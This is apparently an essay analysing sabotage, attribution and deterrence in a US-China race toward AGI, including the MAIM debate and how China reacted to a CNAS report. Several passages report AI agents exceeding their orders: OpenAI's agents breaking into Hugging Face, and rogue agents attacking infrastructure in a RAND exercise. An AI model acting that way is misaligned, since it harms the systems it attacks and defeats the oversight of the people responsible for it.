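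Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. Kreps thinks it is a long period in which everyone expects AGI and nobody knows how close anyone else is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick and visible advance would shorten that period. She also thinks AGI could help governments avoid misunderstandings by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new military doctrine.

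Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners. In 2025 he noted that outside experts were getting days or weeks to test new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. A company in a hurry is easier to break into, and it makes more mistakes of its own, which a nervous government could take for sabotage.

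Kreps and Brundage are partly talking about different speeds. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expects AI to do almost any valuable computer-based task by the end of 2027, so her fast race might seem slow to him. Her argument also depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress through published tests or computing use. She admits that a state could lose by opening up while its rival stays secretive. If racing makes governments more secretive, which seems likely, a faster race would bring the dangers Brundage describes without the clarity Kreps wants.

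CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 experiment that gives some evidence about how uncertainty over a rival's military AI affects decisions in a crisis. It consisted of two tabletop games with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players faced a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival over a small ally, and did not know that the rival was scripted to escalate whatever they did. One randomly chosen group received an estimate of the rival's military AI capability, and the other was told that the capability was unknown. In the first round each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. The group without the estimate wanted more diplomacy, to learn about the rival's capability.

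This counts a little against Kreps, because uncertainty made the players more careful. But the groups were small, so a large difference between them could go undetected. If 7 of 14 players in one group and 13 of 15 in the other had chosen a military response, a standard statistical test would narrowly miss significance. The game also dealt with AI that supports military decisions, and nobody feared that the rival's next model would end the contest. CSIS itself thinks that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

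The risk of preventive sabotage could be highest if AI takes off at an intermediate speed. IAPS reasons that China might not notice a very fast takeoff in time to respond, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. If takeoff lasted months or years, China would probably have time to notice and act. A government that fears a sudden takeoff has a further reason to act early, on weak evidence, because it can't count on a later warning.

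### How China read an American think tank

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by the think tank CNAS on 27 August 2026, recommends holding an exercise on stopping Chinese AGI. The same list of recommendations includes creating a diplomatic channel with China and putting AGI on the channel's agenda. Publishing the paper created an unplanned test of how one side's contingency planning looks to the other.

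The full text covers the available means, including sabotage, cyberattack and bombing. Its author, Jacob Stokes, thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. At an online event a week later, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared this to how earlier policymakers learned about nuclear weapons.

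The Chinese news site Guancha reported that an American think tank had proposed military strikes on Chinese data centres. It quoted an American arms analyst, William Hartung, who called it extremely reckless to attack data centres over what they might do in future. Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere.

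Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in a Communist Party newspaper, treated the report as much closer to official policy. It noted that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later worked in the White House, as Stokes had before him, and suggested that the report's ideas could reach government the same way. This worry is reasonable, since American think tanks supply many officials. The commentary's other evidence is weaker. Stokes had described his method as working backwards "from the science to the policy implications", and Global Times took this as an admission that he had wanted "policy impact". Guancha's Chinese version used the word *yingxiang*, which can mean either implications or influence, so the translation may have caused the misreading. Global Times also treated the American media's silence as approval, though editors may have thought that a think-tank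 report wasn't news.

The type of attack described also differed between languages. Guancha wrote of a "preventive" strike and Global Times of a "preemptive" one. A strike to stop China from developing AGI would be preventive, which is much harder to justify in law than a preemptive strike.

The strongest response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times with a large following. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that he wanted China to treat any attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wrote that China should first hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and then targets in the United States, using long-range missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to pass 1,000 ready nuclear warheads as soon as possible, sooner than the Pentagon's forecast of 2030. He said that he didn't want a war, and that China was more likely to avoid one if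 it took a firmer attitude and prepared better.

Hu applied the deterrence model to the United States. Stokes's contingency planning takes a similar view of China, treating it as a country that Washington may have to stop. If both governments followed such advice, American analysts would see China's nuclear force growing faster than they had forecast and would have to decide whether fear or ambition was the cause, and few would consider that a think-tank report might have contributed.

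There is no public sign that either government has followed it. Hu holds no office, so an American would be wrong to read his post as Beijing's policy, just as a Chinese reader would be wrong to read Stokes's report as Washington's. Western headlines also made the report sound more like a plan than it was. TechRadar's headline said that Stokes wanted to bomb Chinese data centres, although the article quoted his warnings about escalation. The article also asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for the same reasons. The Bulgarian site Dir.bg complained that the report doesn't consider how China would probably respond to a bombing.

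An exercise like the one CNAS recommends could address part of this problem if one team played Chinese officials who had just learned of the exercise. Washington could avoid publicity by holding it in secret, but if Beijing found out, it would have much more reason for alarm than a public report gives it.

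## Responding to an attack: attribution, thresholds and escalation

When a data centre goes offline or a training run fails, investigators may need weeks to find out whether an attack was the cause, but a government in a crisis may have to respond within days. It has to judge what caused the damage, decide how sure it must be before acting, and choose a response that would discourage further attacks without starting a larger conflict.

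### Accident, crime, foreign state or runaway AI

The damage alone seldom shows what caused it, but each kind of cause tends to leave different traces.

| Cause | What investigators might find | Reply that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A worn part or a bug, perhaps with the same fault at other sites | Repairs |
| Crime | A ransom demand, or stolen data for sale | Police work, and pressure on any state that shelters the gang |
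| Foreign state | Long, patient access, nothing taken that anyone could sell, timing that suits a dispute | Anything from a protest to military action |
| Malfunctioning AI system | Very fast activity with no clear political or financial aim | Shutting the system down with its owner's help |

Attackers can fake these signs. NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, displayed a ransom demand but gave victims no way to recover their files. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018.

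An AI system can now also leave traces that look like the work of a state. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used previously unknown vulnerabilities, which investigators have long associated with governments because finding them took rare skill or a lot of money. The intrusion ended on 13 July, but OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Until then, an outsider could reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service. If the victim had been a defence contractor and Chinese ships had been surrounding Taiwan, officials might have had to decide how to respond before the week was over.

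RAND had already studied how officials might handle this kind of confusion. It ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times in 2025 and published it that October. For two hours, between 11 and 14 people played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide.

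Predd and colleagues found that the players wanted a different response to each possible culprit, and that these responses were incompatible. If China was responsible, the players would treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

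The players agreed on some steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also said fear of a second attack would push them towards a more aggressive response. Finding and fixing the vulnerability quickly could therefore reduce the pressure on a government to escalate, as well as protect it from another attack.

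RAND chose the rogue-AI ending in advance, so the exercise doesn't show how likely such an attack is. One of the four groups also consisted mostly of junior analysts. But a real government would face the same choice between incompatible responses, and might find attribution even harder. Experts at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) warned that an AI system running on computers outsiders can't audit would be difficult to trace.

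### How sure a government has to be

Attribution usually takes several steps. Investigators may identify the computers behind an attack without knowing who was using them, or identify the people without knowing who gave the orders. Finland convicted two of the *Fitburg*'s crew but did not establish that a government had sent them. Attackers also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics was made to look like the work of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

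An article in War on the Rocks, a security website, casts doubt on whether governments can often attribute a cyberattack quickly and confidently enough to retaliate. The confidence they need depends on the response. Suppose a response brings a benefit G if the suspect is guilty, mainly by discouraging further attacks, and does harm H if the suspect is innocent. If p is the probability of guilt, responding is worthwhile when p × G > (1 − p) × H, so p has to be above H / (G + H).

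| Reply | Gain if right | Harm if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Cyberattack on the suspect's networks | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| Missile strike | 100 | 900 | 90% |

A government needs different levels of confidence in attribution for different responses, because it would almost never protest if it always required 90% confidence, and would eventually bomb the wrong country if it always accepted 20%.

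Leaders also have to convince other people that they have identified the attacker. *Warring from the virtual to the real*, by Kreps and Das, reports a survey experiment in which Americans were more willing to retaliate when both political parties accepted the attribution. A president who keeps the evidence secret to protect spies may therefore struggle to win support for a response, even if the evidence is good.

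### When sabotage counts as an armed attack

The United Nations Charter allows a state to defend itself by force "if an armed attack occurs". In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force qualify, judged by their scale and effects. A missile that destroyed a large data centre would almost certainly count, while copying a model's weights would not. A sabotaged training run is harder to classify, because it could waste hundreds of millions of dollars without hurting anyone or breaking a machine.

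The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial guide by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre, left such cases open. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack, even though it had broken centrifuges. They also disagreed on whether a cyberattack that crashed a stock market would be an armed attack. France has since said that considerable economic damage could be enough.

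Below this threshold, an injured state may still take countermeasures against the state responsible, meaning non-violent acts that would otherwise be illegal. If it targets the wrong state, it has itself broken the law.

NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In 2021 it added that several smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. It hasn't set a precise threshold, and each member decides what help to give. When Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services in 2022, Albania considered invoking Article 5 but cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead. The treaty covers only Europe, North America and the seas around them, so it wouldn't apply to an attack on an American company's data centre in the Gulf.

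### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A lawful reply can still escalate a conflict. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2020) quotes a RAND definition of escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. By this definition, a state can escalate without realising it if it crosses a threshold that only its opponent considers significant.

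In deliberate escalation, a leader knowingly crosses such a threshold, for example by bombing a rival's data centre in response to a cyberattack. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts as it intended but doesn't realise that its rival will see the action as crossing a threshold. Its hackers might enter a satellite company's network only to read messages, but the rival might think it is about to lose contact with its nuclear forces.

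In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had the wrong location for the Yugoslav arms agency they meant to hit. Many Chinese never believed that explanation. A military hacking agent that went beyond its orders, as OpenAI's agents did in their test, could cause a similar crisis, and its government might find it just as hard to prove that the attack was unintended.

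Threats of retaliation may prevent deliberate escalation, because leaders can weigh them before acting. They do little to prevent accidental escalation, and they can make inadvertent escalation worse by alarming the other side. To reduce those two risks, states need tighter control of their own forces, clear statements about which targets are off limits, and a quick way to talk to each other.

Stating clear limits is difficult for a country that also conducts cyber operations. Schneider points out that American strategy needs two thresholds, because the United States wants its own routine hacking to stay below the level that provokes a violent reply, but also wants rivals to fear a severe reply if they attack American infrastructure. She suggests reserving the higher threshold for violent attacks on American citizens, infrastructure or nuclear capabilities. Sabotage that corrupted a model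 but harmed nobody would probably fall below it.

### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to war

The evidence on past cyber conflict is fairly reassuring. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness compiled the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a public record of cyber operations between rival states. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used it to examine 272 operations from 2000 to 2016 in a study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Only 89 of the operations, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Retaliation was rarely more severe than the original attack.

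Only about 15% of the 272 operations, or 40 cases, tried to degrade or destroy something. The rest were spying or brief disruption, so most of the record is not direct evidence about sabotage. It also leaves out operations that nobody discovered or made public. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* introduced a newer version, but it ends in 2020, well before the present contest over AI.

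Erica and Shawn Lonergan, two American scholars of cyber conflict, argue that cyber operations are a poor means of escalation. A state can retaliate quickly only if it already has access to the right network, which it may not. The effects are uncertain and usually limited. Using a cyber tool may also reveal it and deprive the state of a source of intelligence. Bombing a country over such limited damage would usually seem excessive. States have occasionally responded to hackers with air strikes, as the United States did against Islamic State in 2015 and Israel did against Hamas in 2019, but neither opponent had much ability to escalate in return.

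Public opinion seems to restrain leaders too. In a survey experiment described in Good Authority, a political science publication, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave nearly 1,100 Americans different accounts of an attack on critical infrastructure, varying both the method and the damage. When the attack killed thousands, 42% supported retaliatory air strikes if the attacker had used computers, 55% if it had used conventional weapons and 62% if it had used nuclear weapons. This suggests that people respond to the method of an attack as well as its effects.

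Kreps and Schneider suggest that cyberattacks are harder to attribute and less frightening than explosions. *Responding to Uncertainty* reviews research that casts some doubt on the second explanation, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism. Still, 42% is a lot of support for an act of war. People's answers also depend on the damage. According to The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), Leal and Musgrave found in another survey that respondents favored the same retaliation for billions of dollars in economic losses as for several deaths.

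People who can choose among many responses tend to be cautious. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey experiment in which 52% of 800 people chose to de-escalate, 30% chose mild diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose stronger action. In the related war games, players representing Beijing mostly preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically.

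Cyber retaliation may not deter further attacks, though. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, describes an American operation that shut down a Russian troll farm on the day of the 2018 elections. There was no evidence that it discouraged later Russian attacks. A government may do better to choose a cyber response that disables something it wants stopped, rather than one meant to send a message.

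### Overconfidence in the nuclear war games

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a larger series of war games, with 580 players in 115 teams, that revealed a danger these surveys could not. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams learned that they could probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command with a cyberattack, some that the neighbour could do this to them, some both and some neither. Each team usually faced two crises, the second much more serious than the first.

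| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Could disable the neighbour's command, own command safe | 41% | 21% |
| Could disable the neighbour's command, own command vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Own command vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Most vulnerable teams became more cautious, although many theorists had expected them to strike first for fear of losing their weapons. The bolder teams were those that believed they could disable the enemy, and they often combined the cyberattack with air strikes or raids on the enemy's nuclear forces. Over 30% of the teams that had no such cyber weapon in the second crisis included one in their plans anyway.

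Some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders or automatic systems the authority to launch. One of these teams ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the enemy merely attacked its command network. This would protect the ability to retaliate but make a mistaken launch more likely.

The nuclear results rest on few cases, since a typical group had fewer than 30 teams and 21% is only about six of them. Nobody played the neighbour, and the game's designers deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful. The finding about confidence is still useful because the instructions used almost the same uncertain language for a team's own cyber weapon and its vulnerability, yet players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability.

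### Would states show the same restraint over AI?

Nobody has direct evidence on how a nuclear power would respond to major sabotage of its AI. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that no cyber operation has yet occurred in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. It concludes that existing research gives no basis for confidence that such operations would calm a crisis or even leave it unchanged.

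Robert Jervis and Jason Healey reached a similar view in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). They argue that cyber operations relieve pressure in calm periods by giving leaders a way to act without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, the same operations create more opportunities for mistakes and misreadings, and each side's moves can provoke the other's until leaders have few choices left. Most of the 272 operations happened in calm periods.

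Some of the Lonergans' reasons would probably still apply to AI. A government whose laboratory was sabotaged might have no access to the rival's laboratories, and would be reluctant to reveal any access it had. But their point about limited damage depends on how much the victim thinks it has lost, and a leader who expects the next model to decide the balance of power might see a failed training run as a defeat.

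The public might not share that leader's view, since most people would never have heard of the model and nobody would have died. Pressure to retaliate would then come mainly from officials and companies, whom these surveys didn't study. By contrast, a physical attack in peacetime, similar to the strikes on data centres during the open wars of 2026, would be visible and might kill staff. Visibility and deaths both make the public more willing to support force.

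Overconfidence seems likely to carry over to AI sabotage. A government that had found a secret way to disable its rival's military AI might expect to win a war quickly, and so be more willing to start one. The sabotage might then fail because the rival had changed its software or kept a manual backup.

### Attacks that look like preparation for nuclear war

In "Escalation through Entanglement" (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment described another way a limited attack could become a nuclear crisis. Nuclear and conventional forces increasingly share satellites, radars and communications, which he calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for instance, can detect both nuclear missiles and conventional missiles fired at American bases. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore has a reason to blind those satellites, but the United States could take this as preparation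 for a nuclear strike.

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States could consider using nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, including those on nuclear command or warning systems.

AI could create more of these shared systems. Suppose one cloud provider's site hosts both a frontier training run and software that searches satellite images for enemy missile launchers. A rival cuts the site's power to delay the training run. To the defence ministry, the attack looks like an attempt to hide missile movements. The ministry's nuclear command may be on a separate network, but an anxious government wouldn't know whether that network would be attacked next.

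Spying alone might lead a state to escalate. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes the worry that a state could find an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis, mistake the spying for preparation to attack, and strike first. It also notes that studies have found little link between cyberattacks and escalation, so this remains a fear about an untested situation.

CSIS warns that a state trying to disable its rival's military algorithms must avoid blinding the rival so completely that it triggers an automatic nuclear response. Some players in its 2023 crisis games thought it essential to watch the enemy more closely, but worried that the enemy's automated warning systems might misclassify additional surveillance aircraft or satellites as escalation.

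Governments could reduce the danger by keeping nuclear warning and command systems off commercial sites that a rival might want to attack for other reasons. This separation would be more reassuring if the rival knew about it, but a government might hesitate to reveal that much about its network. A state planning an attack has a harder task, because it needs to know everything else the target site supports, and commercial clouds constantly move work between buildings.

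### A failed training run during a Taiwan crisis

Two reasonable threat models can lead to opposite responses, as a hypothetical case shows. For nine days, China has been stopping ships bound for Taiwan. At a leading American laboratory, a five-month training run suddenly starts to produce nonsense. Engineers restart the run from an earlier checkpoint, but it fails again. They then find an unexplained login to the management network from three weeks earlier.

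Two advisers brief the president. One has a threat model in which Beijing considers the new AI model a decisive weapon and is using the crisis to stop it. The other thinks China gains from copying American models and would use its best access against ports and military networks, because an unfinished model can't affect this month's fighting.

They agree that investigators would find a login like this one in 10% of ordinary faults, 60% of attacks by China or criminals, and 50% of cases in which one of the laboratory's own AI agents had misbehaved. Their new estimates come from multiplying each starting estimate by the matching figure and scaling the results to add up to 100%.

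| Possible cause | First adviser, before the login | First adviser, after | Second adviser, before the login | Second adviser, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 60% | 21% | 90% | 62% |
| Chinese sabotage | 30% | 62% | 3% | 12% |
| The laboratory's own AI agent | 8% | 14% | 5% | 17% |
| Criminals | 2% | 4% | 2% | 8% |

Under the earlier table, a retaliatory cyberattack requires 60% confidence and a private protest requires 20%. The first adviser recommends attacking Chinese networks tonight. The second wouldn't send even a protest, and wants the laboratory to restrict its own agents and keep looking for a bug.

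The earlier table may not apply in a crisis, however. Chinese officials who found American hackers in their networks that week might conclude that an attack on their forces was about to begin. If this doubled the harm of a mistaken reply from 30 to 60, the confidence needed would rise to 75%, and the first adviser would wait too. But the gain from a correct reply might also rise if it stopped a further attack on the ports.

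More evidence could settle the disagreement. Suppose a three-day search would find software belonging to a known Chinese group in 80% of cases in which China had sabotaged the run, and in 5% of other cases. If the search found the software, the first adviser's estimate would rise to 96% and the second's to 69%, so both would support a reply under the original 60% threshold. If it found nothing, their estimates would fall to 25% and 3%, and neither would support a reply.

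A three-day delay is tolerable here because the armed forces don't need the unfinished model. In the meantime, the government can isolate the site, check the software that schedules military transport, and ask Beijing about the login through the channel for AI incidents the two countries have agreed to set up. If the failure had been in the transport software itself, officials would have to decide quickly.

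The search would be less useful if Chinese spies were common at American laboratories. If investigators found the spies' software in 10% of innocent cases, the second adviser would be only 53% confident and would still oppose a cyberattack. The investigators would then need to show what the intruder had changed, as well as who it was.

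## Deterrence by threatened sabotage, and the dispute over it

Saboteurs usually prefer secrecy, but a state could announce that it will sabotage certain AI projects, hoping that its rivals never start them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. Some of their sharpest critics share their fear of superintelligence and doubt only that threats of sabotage would contain it.

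### The argument and its conditions

The argument has four steps.

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival controls it. A rival in control could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control could get everyone killed.
2. AI projects are easy to damage, because they depend on large, visible data centres, leaky networks and a fragile supply of chips.
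3. States that fear for their survival will therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeds.
4. If every power knows this, none will dare to make a bid for dominance, and careful management can make the standoff stable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats an "intelligence recursion" as the most dangerous bid for AI dominance. AI systems would do all the research on their own successors, and a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. The paper also argues against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because rivals would have a reason to attack a government crash programme.

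The first three steps are a prediction about how states will behave. The fourth depends on governments doing things they don't do now, so it is partly a recommendation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that the paper blurred prediction and recommendation. Someone defending the paper in an unsigned reply below their article admitted that the paper could have been clearer. The Center for AI Safety has urged policymakers to implement the strategy, so the strategy's supporters also mean it as advice.

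That advice comes with several conditions. States should make clear how they would escalate, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. They should build large AI data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also accept transparency measures such as inspections, which would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a shopping assistant.

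The strategy also calls for states to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed to sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's weapons. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, explains that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. For the same reason, IAPS's Oscar Delaney lists not pursuing SL5 among the policies for anyone who wants MAIM to work. A laboratory that follows this advice can't also aim for the protection that the SL5 Task Force wants.

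### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither attacks. Under MAIM, a state has to carry out its threat before the event it fears, rather than after it as under MAD, because a rival that already had superintelligence might be able to block any response.

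This makes waiting more dangerous. A government with submarines at sea can wait out a doubtful warning of nuclear attack because it could still retaliate if the warning proved true, but waiting out a doubtful warning about superintelligence may lose a government its only chance to stop it. Mazarr argues that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

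Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. The last column of this table gives a judgment on whether each one still matters when the threat is to attack in advance.

| Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI | Does the difference matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable trigger | Progress is gradual | Yes, since rivals need to know what to avoid |
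| Each side can see an attack coming | Projects may be hidden or hard to interpret | Yes, since the whole threat depends on noticing in time |
| The victim knows who attacked | A saboteur may stay hidden | Not for stopping a project, but it does for sending a warning |
| Forces survive a first strike | Nobody knows what an AI-enabled attack could disable | Only if the project succeeds before the sabotage |
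| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail or cause only a delay | Yes |
| Weapons stay under control | An AI system might not | Yes, because it gives even the developer's allies a reason to worry |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Few governments have considered it | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) gave the fullest defence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They replied that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid, and that the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison. They call this pre-emption, although by the usual definitions it is prevention. Their aim is also more modest than MAD's. They want to delay a destabilising project for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

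Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that it doesn't require forces that can survive a nuclear strike. Their claim that it doesn't require attribution is less convincing, because they also say that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The saboteur can't deliver that warning while staying hidden. If the rival's engineers think a bug caused a failed training run, they will fix the bug and carry on. If they blame the wrong country, they will misunderstand whose line they crossed.

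### Can a rival see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that a government relying on MAIM can make two kinds of mistake. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when the chips were for a national cloud service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and lose the race without knowing it was nearly over.

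Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips, compute and data centres are easier to count than better methods, which can matter as much. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors.
- A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it and leaders to respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are working on frontier models, so there is a great deal to watch.
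- Spying can itself cause a crisis, and the same spies could steal the methods they were sent to monitor. A state could also spread false information to make its own programme look weaker.

He also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. This seems less likely than the other dangers he raises, because striking a training site first does little to protect the attacker.

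Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are problems in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it, and that inspections would improve visibility.

The first answer is only half right, because a policy of sabotage makes misunderstandings more dangerous even though it doesn't create them. Suppose each of two governments has a 3% chance every year of mistaking harmless work for a bid for dominance. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is about 46%. Such a mistake could lead to an attack under a policy of sabotage, when it might otherwise lead to an angry meeting. If inspections cut each government's yearly chance to 0.5%, the ten-year figure would fall to just under 10%. That is a strong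 argument for inspections, and it is equally strong whether or not anyone threatens sabotage.

China and the United States would also differ in how well they could monitor each other's AI development. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. On the other hand, Chinese developers publish more of their models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, another paper from 2025, considers a regime of threatened sabotage a possible default, but says it would be stable only if both sides could see enough of each other's work and do enough damage.

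### Where is the line?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against the general theory of deterrence. The institute objects that states would act too late under MAIM. It is unlikely to object to force on principle, since its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on frontier AI.

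On this account, deterrence needs a line that a rival must cross to reach the feared result, and that others can monitor and explain. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The rival must stand to lose more than it gains by crossing the line, and it must care about such losses.

MAIM's clearest red line is fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks a decisive weapon may be only a short step beyond it. Developers would also approach that line gradually, with AI doing a slightly larger share of the research each month, so no month would stand out as the time to act. Deterrence theorists call this "salami slicing".

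An earlier line based on what models can do would also have problems. A model trained to be better at ordinary programming will also be better at AI research, so a ban on one would cover the other. Even developers can't predict exactly how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it better tools.

The plan is also partly circular. The paper suggests a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections, the state may not know when to carry out the threat.

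Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Judges likewise enforce laws that use words like "reasonable". They concede that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would be useless, but argue that states could start with a rough one and clarify it through continuing talks.

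Ambiguity does work in their examples, partly because a government can go for decades without attacking a rival's power grid and give up nothing it needs. But the ordinary work of AI developers brings them closer to the point that might provoke sabotage, and they fall behind competitors if they stop early. An ambiguous threat would probably deter an obvious crash programme much better than it would deter a series of slightly better models.

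The essay doesn't directly resolve this circularity, but it suggests a possible solution. If laboratories are as easy to penetrate as it claims, spies could supply enough evidence to justify the first demands for inspection. That would help China more than the United States if Arnold is right about the two countries' security.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are far easier to monitor than a model's capabilities. But such a line would block the development of advanced AI, and therefore its benefits, for as long as it held. Hendrycks and Khoja say that verification could support earlier lines if a line at automated research proved too late, so they disagree with MIRI less than it first appears.

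### Would a rival act, and would it work?

A threat of sabotage also fails to deter if its target doesn't believe it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would see American superintelligence as a mortal danger, because they think China was only about six months behind and could probably steal the best American models. They also point out that China could be deterred from sabotage. The American nuclear posture of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might see American dominance as a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation.

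Hendrycks and Khoja respond to doubts about states' motive for sabotage by arguing that recursion, in which AI is used to improve AI, could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. They also note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, whatever their leaders believe about superintelligence.

They say much less about China's fear of retaliation, which their own example makes harder to dismiss. If an ambiguous nuclear threat has protected the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres. Physical attacks are riskier still. Delaney observes that China seems unable to use its longest-range missiles for a strike that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear.

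A state can still make a threat credible without being willing to start a nuclear war. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither will deliberately start a fire that burns them both, but each can make one more likely. Gradual escalation applies the same kind of pressure, and it is probably the best answer to the charge that the threat is a bluff. But it works by making an accident more likely, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of stability.

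The evidence from actual attacks is mixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War and later cyber operations against Iran and North Korea. Of these targets, only North Korea already had nuclear weapons, and it had few. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex show that a large nuclear arsenal doesn't automatically protect a country's data centres, but Ukraine and Russia had already been fighting for years.

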